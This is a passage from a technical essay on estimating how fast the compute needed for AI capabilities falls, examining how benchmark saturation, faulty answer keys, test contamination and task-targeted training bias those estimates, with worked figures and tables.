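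The ninefold correction is much less certain than the direction of the bias. Whitfill calls the argument a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Still, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

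The developer terms in Mertens and colleagues' regression partly solve the problem by removing lasting differences between companies. They cannot remove differences among one company's own models, which are large, as the 41-fold spread in efficiency shows. If a company gives its most promising methods the largest training runs, the bias returns. Whitfill thinks this objection applies to almost all estimates from released models, and recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random.

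After reviewing the objections and the published figures, Ho estimates that compute requirements fall about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That means they halve every 3.6 months, with a range from about 2 to 12 months. The error ranges of the studies he collected for Epoch AI extend from 1.1× to 300× a year, or from about seven years to six weeks per halving. He attributes the uncertainty mainly to a shortage of good data. Compute figures are often missing, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend.

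## What saturation does to the estimate

The S-shaped curve that benchmark scores follow as models improve has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that blind guessing earns, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. With a perfect answer key the ceiling is 100%. If some of the listed answers are wrong, it is lower, because a model that answers those questions correctly gets no credit. In symbols,

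score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(x)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and x measures the model's ability. To recover x from a score, an analyst calculates

x = ln((score − floor) / (ceiling − score))

Ordinary log-odds are the special case with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

Raw scores understate progress near a benchmark's ceiling. Suppose each tenfold gain in efficiency adds 0.79 log-odds, the slope that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. The first tenfold gain lifts a model from 50% to 69%, but the fifth lifts it only from 96% to 98%. An analyst who fitted a straight line to the raw scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

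Converting the scores to log-odds removes this distortion but magnifies random error. If a test has n independent questions and a model gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its log-odds is 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). For a test of 500 questions, the slope of 0.79 translates that error into compute as follows:

| Score | Standard error in points | Standard error in log-odds | Equivalent factor in compute |
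|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 1.3× |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.11 | 1.4× |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.21 | 1.8× |
| 98% | 0.6 | 0.32 | 2.5× |

A model at 98% misses ten questions. Three lucky guesses would reduce that to seven, which looks like a 2.9-fold saving in compute.

This kind of noise can shift a regression estimate in either direction, but it mostly makes progress look faster in a threshold line, because a small model that passes by luck sets a record.

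### A ceiling below 100%

Suppose 5% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, so the true ceiling is 95%, but the analyst assumes it is 100%. A model's true log-odds of answering correctly rise from 2 to 3. With a perfect key, its score would rise from 88.1% to 95.3%. With the faulty key, it scores 95% of those values, so its score rises from 83.7% to 90.5%. The analyst converts these scores to log-odds with the ordinary formula and gets 1.63 and 2.25, a gain of 0.62 instead of 1.

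If each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 log-odds, the real gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(1/0.79), or 18, and the apparent gain is equivalent to multiplying it by 10^(0.62/0.79), or 6. If the model and its predecessor came out two years apart and used the same training compute, the correct halving time would be 5.7 months, but the analyst would report 9.2 months. The mistake matters much less in the middle of the curve, where a gain from log-odds of 0 to 1 would be estimated at 15× instead of 18×.

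Ignoring the floor set by guessing has a similar effect on low scores. On a test with four options, a rise in true log-odds from −3 to −2 lifts the score from 28.6% to 33.9%. Without a correction for guessing, the gain looks like 0.25 log-odds instead of 1, and an 18× gain in effective compute looks like 2×.

Saturation makes progress look too slow in these examples, but it can also make progress look too fast. The 6× figure assumes that the slope of 0.79 came from scores that the ceiling had not affected. If the analyst estimated the slope from the same compressed scores, it would shrink in the same proportion as the yearly gain, and the two errors would cancel. If only the slope is compressed, progress looks too fast. That can happen when the largest models have reached the ceiling while the smaller ones, which supply most of the evidence on yearly gains, are still in the middle of the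 score range. A slope of 0.49 instead of 0.79 would raise the estimate from 18× to about 110×.

Assuming too low a ceiling also exaggerates progress. If the true ceiling is 100% and the analyst assumes 95%, a rise in log-odds from 1 to 2 looks like a rise of 1.34, and an 18× gain looks like 49×. Repairing the answer key has the same effect if earlier models were scored with the faulty key and later models with the corrected one. A model with true log-odds of 3 scores 90.5% with the faulty key and 95.3% with the corrected one, which looks like a ninefold gain although the model has not changed.

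Misjudging the ceiling affects a threshold line less. Two models that both score 80% on the same version of a test are equally good at it, wherever the ceiling is, and the analyst doesn't have to convert the scores to log-odds. However, changing the version of the test changes how good a model must be to reach the threshold.

### Wrong answer keys

MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that preceded MMLU-Pro, is a well-known case. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot go much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. How much effective compute those 3.8 points represent depends on where the analyst puts the ceiling. With a correction for guessing and the slope from MMLU-Pro, the possibilities are:

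| Assumed ceiling | Gain in log-odds | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no errors) | 0.39 | 3× |
| 95.1% (models match a wrong answer a quarter of the time) | 0.63 | 6× |
| 93.5% (models never match a wrong answer) | 0.83 | 11× |

The scores alone don't show which row is right. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

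Errors were far more common in FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

Before that update, the benchmark seemed to have a low ceiling. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined 32 runs of GPT-5 and found that the share of problems solved at least once was levelling off below 50%. All the models Epoch AI had tested solved 57% between them across all their runs, and Epoch AI estimated that repeated attempts would solve less than 70%. Some of the unsolved problems were probably too hard for models at the time. Others may have had wrong answers in the answer key, in which case errors in the benchmark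 caused part of the apparent limit.

Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key, and these tests can be wrong too. In SWE-bench Verified, models must fix faults in real software. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that OpenAI found many of the benchmark's frequently failed tasks have tests that reject working solutions.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 in fourteen months

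Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems. When Epoch AI announced it in July 2025, the best model had solved three of its 48 problems (6.25%), according to Manifold's prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The next two scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the rest come from OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

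| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 6% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the best scores took at most 13 months to climb from 13% to above 80%, which is most of the steep part of the curve. Estimating a halving time for frontier models would require several models released at different times during that climb, all with known training compute, which their developers rarely publish.

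The change of version makes the series even harder to use. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the original version. Epoch AI later removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected 12. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all seven of the removed problems, its score would rise to 18 out of 41, or 44%. If it had also answered all 12 corrected problems correctly without getting credit, its score would be 73%. That extreme is unlikely, but some of the rise from 38% to 83% may well come from the corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records earlier faults, from January 2026, that had affected two other results, one of them because of the grading program.

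When scores are near 100%, a single problem can greatly change the compute estimate. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. One more failure would have lowered its log-odds by 0.72, which looks like an eightfold difference in compute at the MMLU-Pro slope. In the middle of the scale, one problem corresponds to a factor of 1.3 in compute. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so it cannot be used in a regression.

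### Old thresholds and new benchmarks

A threshold in the middle of the scale remains usable when the best models reach the ceiling. Small models will continue to reach 50% with less and less compute, so the benchmark can still measure catch-up progress if someone keeps testing small models on it.

A low threshold stops measuring progress sooner than a high one. Suppose the first model to reach it used 10^24 FLOP, the requirement halves every four months, and nobody trains models with less than 10^22 FLOP because smaller ones have no practical use. After about 27 months, even the smallest models reach the threshold. The record for least compute then stays at 10^22 FLOP however much methods improve. An analyst who compares the start and end of a four-year period will find a 100-fold fall and report a halving time of 7.2 months. A line fitted only to the record-setting models gives the correct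 four months, but it covers only the first 27 months and would look the same if methods had stopped improving after that.

Researchers usually respond to saturation by writing a harder benchmark, but models then start on the flat lower part of the new benchmark's curve. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* asks models to use the proof-checking language Lean to prove or disprove 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved two (3%). Solving one more would look like a 3.4-fold gain in compute at the MMLU-Pro slope. A model that solves none has no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to leave it out or invent a value for it.

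Early results are also a poor guide to a new benchmark's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits an S-curve to each of 38 benchmarks and probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because most of their scores lie on the flat part of the curve. An analyst who switches from a saturated benchmark to a new one therefore has poor measurements before and after the switch. This problem motivates attempts to join benchmarks into one scale. Prediction loss has an unknown lower limit, though it has no chance floor or answer key.

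### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They drew candidates from 61 reports by major AI developers and from widely cited papers, then added others to cover more languages and formats. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable at a lower level, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and scores may spread out again as models improve.

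To measure saturation, they compared the best score s₁ with the fifth-best score s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. An index of 0.7, the threshold for "high saturation", corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

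The share of 48% depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. A test with 400 questions is therefore treated as if it had 20. If scores are around 90%, that test counts as highly saturated when the top five models are within about six points of each other. The ordinary formula would require them to be within about 1.3 points, so fewer benchmarks would qualify. Switching formulas hardly changes the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same one of the study's five categories. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. The study therefore found closely bunched top scores on about half of these benchmarks, which does not show that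 models had mastered them.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older benchmarks tending to be more saturated and larger ones less. The effect of age was modest in the raw comparison, where 42.9% of the benchmarks from the previous two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant. The effect of size comes partly from how the index is defined, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

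Hiding the test questions made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. It also didn't matter whether models chose from a list or wrote their own answers. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. The number of citations had no significant effect once the researchers allowed for the benchmarks' age.

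Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, was one example, but its first version is now close to saturated. In OpenAI's table from September 2026, all five models with a result on that version score 97.5% or 98.5%.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's tasks range from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and for each model it fits the curve

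chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A time horizon isn't a compute figure, but a halving time with a fixed time horizon as its threshold would inherit any error in h.

Lee reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A conventional benchmark compresses the scores of very good models. A time horizon estimate can keep rising, but the upper limit of its confidence interval becomes very uncertain because the suite contains too few tasks that such a model fails. Joel Becker of METR said of a 14.5-hour estimate that adding or removing one task could have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

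The shape of the curve adds to the problem. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that models occasionally fail very easy tasks. To accommodate those failures, the fitting procedure chooses a shallower curve. With no tasks above 30 hours to hold down the far end, a shallower curve crosses 50% later, so failures on easy tasks can lengthen the estimated horizon. METR tested this and several other choices:

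| Change to the analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks whose text is public | 7.2 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7.6 hours |

In the second row, the model's time horizon falls by a quarter even though its assumed record is better than its real one. The adjustment in the last row is very uncertain, but there is a sound reason for it. When task lengths are noisy, the longest tasks are more likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve them.

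Errors of this kind can look like acceleration because they mainly affect the newest models. Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. Its interval runs from below GPT-5.2's estimate to about 11 times that estimate. Since both models faced the same tasks, the comparison is probably somewhat more reliable than the interval suggests. But adjusting for noisy task lengths shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third and made no substantial difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. Lee concludes that nobody can say whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

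The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

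The long-run trend is less fragile than the latest data point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR has added harder tasks more than once. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The added hard tasks narrowed the intervals. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. People had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the others were estimates. The revision also shortened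 the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mainly because METR had changed the tasks.

Enlarging the suite helped only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated, and in May a notice on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, so models are still at the floor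 on that task, at least.

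## What contamination does to the estimate

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions or answers during training can score above its real ability. This shortens the estimated halving time if later models gain more from it than earlier ones. Researchers have tried to measure the inflation in several ways, but none detects all of it.

### How test material reaches training data

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train language models on text from the web. People copy test sets into code repositories, discuss questions on forums and post worked solutions. Sometimes the answers were online before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of bugs that programmers had already fixed in open-source projects, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that many developers train on such projects.

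Developers can also introduce test material through data they prepare themselves. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model. The data for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the mistake. Many developers also use language models to create more training text by rewriting existing text, which can reword leaked questions.

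A model trained before a benchmark existed cannot have been trained on it. After publication, copies of the benchmark and solutions to it accumulate, and training corpora have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, so later models have probably been trained on more of this material. The bias is likely to be worst when the first model on a threshold line is older than the benchmark and the later models are newer. This can easily happen because researchers often run new benchmarks on existing models.

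However, the inflation cancels out if contamination raises all the models' scores equally, and progress looks too slow if it raises the older models' scores more. Older scores can be more inflated when later developers filter their training data better, or when the first model on the trend line was heavily contaminated.

### Searching for matching text

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of consecutive words or tokens from the test. They can delete the matches before training, or compare the finished model's scores on matched and unmatched questions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's developers used such a comparison to estimate that contamination might have raised scores by up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another. GPT-4's developers concluded that contamination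 had very little effect on their results.

The result of a contamination check can depend on the length of the strings researchers search for. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports a statistically significant effect on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, for a one-billion-parameter model when the researchers searched for 13-token strings, but not when they searched for 20-token strings.

Matching also misses questions that appear in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve a test question. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the rest, using a language model to judge the closest candidates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces programming-contest problems they examined. Many of these duplicates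 are probably coincidences. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have written many times. Combined, the published filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed only 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

Comparing matched with unmatched questions can also miss inflation. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves, so comparing them would have shown no inflation despite the gain of roughly 20 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not rise, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it, so the lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the model had learned nothing more general.

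For most models on a threshold line, an outside analyst cannot search for matches at all, because the developers keep the training data secret.

### Writing the test again

An analyst without access to the training data can check for contamination by giving models a new test of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems published in 2021. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with a similar number of solution steps and answers of similar size. The two sets seem closely matched. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Others solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

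The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developer protected only that model from contamination. They think it is more likely that a sufficiently capable model can solve new problems just as well as ones it has seen.

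The gap between the two tests includes every advantage specific to the old questions, whether or not it comes from contamination. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps (rank correlation 0.36), so memorised questions probably explain some of the gap. Developers may also have chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K. But practice on similar arithmetic problems raises both scores and leaves no gap. Chance also affects the gap, since a score near 50% on 1,205 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points.

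The pattern in GSM1k is a problem for threshold lines because Phi models are small and need little compute, so they are likely to set records. A line that starts with a large, nearly clean model and ends with a small one whose score is inflated will be too steep, even if most models in the data are clean.

An older experiment on ImageNet came out differently. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals and followed the same labelling procedure. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on this new test, ImageNetV2, but their ranking hardly changed. The version of AlexNet they tested fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model from 82.9% to 72.2%.

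If years of tuning against the same test had caused these drops, later models should have lost more points than earlier ones, but they lost slightly fewer. Recht and colleagues also found that models scored almost exactly the same on the easiest of the candidate photographs as on the old test. They concluded that the new photographs were somewhat harder and that overfitting to the old test was unlikely to explain the drops.

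In log-odds, the best model lost slightly more than AlexNet, 0.62 against 0.50. At the MMLU-Pro slope, that difference would look like a 1.4-fold saving in compute, which is negligible over the six years between the two models. A threshold line through finished models might not change at all, because if two tests rank models identically, every model that beats AlexNet on one also beats it on the other, and the same models set the records. This is reassuring for the ImageNet estimates, but we can infer little from it about language models, because the worry with ImageNet was repeated testing, whereas language models may have trained on the answers.

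### Questions newer than the training data

When a benchmark records the date of each question, analysts can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. A sharp fall at that date suggests contamination. The comparison doesn't require access to the training data, but it is valid only if the developer has given the correct cutoff date and the questions have not become harder. A new contest problem may also need the same algorithm as one from 2019, and the comparison will not detect the advantage of a model trained on the older problem.

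Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that keep adding new questions, but new questions can shift the threshold used in a halving-time estimate. To prevent this, the analyst should run the old and new models on one set of questions, all written after the newest model's training data ends. No model can then have seen the exact questions, and the threshold stays fixed.

### SWE-bench Verified

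OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because models could recall the benchmark's contents. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each of the 500 tasks over up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or details of the task description word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

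GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when the software's developers had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Contamination could therefore have inflated GPT-5.2's score by as much as the recent gain. However, GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the answers, and earlier models may have solved the same tasks from memory, in which case part of the inflation would cancel out when the models' scores are compared.

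The benchmark's faulty tests increased the advantage that models gained from contamination. Of the 138 often-failed tasks that OpenAI examined, 59.4%, or about 82, had serious faults. Even a capable model will usually fail such a task unless it remembers the official fix. If all 82 tasks were impossible without knowing the fix, an uncontaminated model could score at most 84%.

Questioning a model can show that it has seen a task, but not how many points it gained from having seen it, and OpenAI does not estimate that gain. A model that cannot recite a fix may still benefit from having seen it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

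### Contaminating models on purpose

The most direct way to measure inflation is to train models with and without the test questions. Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch with about 20 tokens per parameter and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points. They kept 10,000 other questions out of the training data for comparison. Accuracy on the two kinds of question was:

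| Parameters | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

These results can be converted into compute without assuming a slope. Four exposures raised the smallest model's score to 48.1%, between the scores of the clean models with 350 and 774 million parameters. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size. Interpolating between those two models shows that a clean model would need about 27 times as much compute as the smallest model to score 48.1%.

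Inflation also varied with model size. Four exposures to a test raised the smallest model's score by 0.24 log-odds and the largest model's by 0.65. If a large early model and a small later one had both seen a test four times, the early model's score would be inflated more, making catch-up progress look too slow. At the frontier, where later models tend to be larger, the same effect would make progress look too fast.

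Most developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the extra text weakens the effect of contamination. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15 times as much text, 12 exposures no longer made a detectable difference. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of OLMo-7B, an earlier Olmo model. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of the gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

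A model has less time to forget test questions that leak near the end of its training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a finished model with 7 billion parameters was trained further on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million. The leaked tests therefore raised the score by more than half as much as an 80-fold increase in clean data.

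Tests that require a written solution seem harder to inflate with exact copies. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing zero to 3,162 copies of the questions and solutions from MATH, a test made up of competition problems. With up to ten copies, scores stayed close to those of models trained on no copies. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum, but accuracy fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Models this small can solve hardly any MATH problems without memorizing them, so the experiment does not show how memorization and real skill combine in a large model.

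Reworded questions may do more damage than exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on data that contained duplicates of half of MuSR's questions at that rate. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean-data model's score fell from 57% to 51% during training.

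### What six points do to a halving time

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Suppose a similar model would score 50% without contamination but scores 56% with it. This raises its log-odds by 0.24, which looks like a 2.0-fold saving in compute at the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.79. The table shows the halving times an analyst would get by comparing this model with an uncontaminated earlier one.

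| True rate | Correct halving time | Models one year apart | Models two years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 10× a year | 3.6 months | 2.8 months | 3.1 months |
| 60× a year | 2.0 months | 1.7 months | 1.9 months |

If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the contamination error shortens the estimated halving time by two-fifths over one year, but it has little effect if the factor is 60. These figures assume that GSM8K has the same slope as MMLU-Pro.

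### The densing law

One well-known estimate of efficiency gains relies entirely on old public tests. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

The effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to reach the same score. To calculate it, the researchers trained six small models, with 5 to 830 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They fitted a curve that predicts the models' loss on the benchmark answers from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

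loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

They then used larger existing models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts score from loss. Inverting both curves converts any score into an effective number of parameters, assuming the reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open models on five benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, MBPP and two others. They fitted a line through the highest densities and found that density doubled about every 95 days, which they round to about three months. The parameters needed for a given score therefore halve in that time. A later version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

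This is not a compute-halving time, because it also reflects growth in training data. The reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens, so a model trained on more text gets a higher density even if its developers have found no better methods. Llama 1, early in the period, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. If a new model needs a thirtieth of the parameters but ten times the text, training compute falls only threefold.

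Contamination could add to the apparent gain. The line follows the densest models, so models with inflated scores are more likely to set it. Xiao and colleagues left out models with instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, because the tuning data may resemble the tests. They acknowledge that many developers already mix such data into the main training run. The 2024 paper does not check its result on a decontaminated test. Xiao and colleagues leave the problem to future work, where they plan to use newly written tests.

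*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no such trend in how well 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026 recalled facts. The densing law predicts a gain of 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed number of parameters. The measured gain was 0.13 points, indistinguishable from zero. Contamination of the older benchmarks could explain part of the contrast. But the paper's explanation is that a model needs a certain number of parameters to store facts, however good the training methods, while reasoning has become more efficient. The result shows that the densing law does not hold for every ability, but not that the gains on reasoning tests are false.

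### Contamination beside real progress

Contamination can be widespread and still account for little of the measured fall in compute. Zhang and colleagues found that even the most overfitted models could solve new problems. Even without its six extra points, Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems in GSM1k, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. If the two models had trained on the same amount of text, Phi-2 would have needed a twenty-fifth of the compute, whereas the inflation in its score was equivalent to a factor of about two in compute.

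Score inflation would also have to keep growing to produce the fastest published rates. Suppose true progress were 3× a year and contamination explained the rest of the 16× median from Scher's threshold lines. At the MMLU-Pro slope, contamination would have to add another 0.57 log-odds to later models' scores every year, enough to lift a score from 50% to 64%. That increase would have to hold on average across ten benchmarks, whereas the largest gap in GSM1k was 8 points on one benchmark.

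The argument is weaker for short periods. Scher's lines at 30 to 45 points each cover less than ten months. Over eight months, a single rise in inflation of nine or ten points would make 3× a year look like 16× a year. Spiesberger and colleagues produced inflation of that size at a realistic rate of exposure, though only on one benchmark.

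## Training aimed at the kind of task being tested

Task-specific training can raise a model's benchmark score without using any of the benchmark's questions. It uses material that resembles the benchmark's tasks, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions or web pages chosen for their similarity to school mathematics. This breaks no rule of testing, and even a newly written test of the same kind won't reveal it. If newer models have had more of this training than older ones, they reach a given score with less compute, and the estimated halving time gets shorter.

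### Older and newer models at equal compute

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much of newer models' advantage comes from practice on the kind of task being tested. They compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained later, using 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Base models have not yet had separate training to follow instructions or chat. They chose that date because developers' technical reports began to mention training methods that could provide such practice in late 2023. For example, Qwen's developers mixed instruction data (requests paired with good answers) into the main training run, and Llama 3's developers settled their data mixture by testing how each choice affected benchmark scores.

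The comparison uses the regression

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log(training compute) − c) + θ × N + error

where r is the score from guessing, c is the level of log compute below which models only guess, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. It came to 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

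The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, or fine-tuning. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Each model went through the material three times, which took very little compute compared with its original training. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only slightly. Afterwards, older and newer models differed by about half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

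Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the gap artificially by fine-tuning older models on the same material for a single pass. The fine-tuned models beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models' advantage over older ones.

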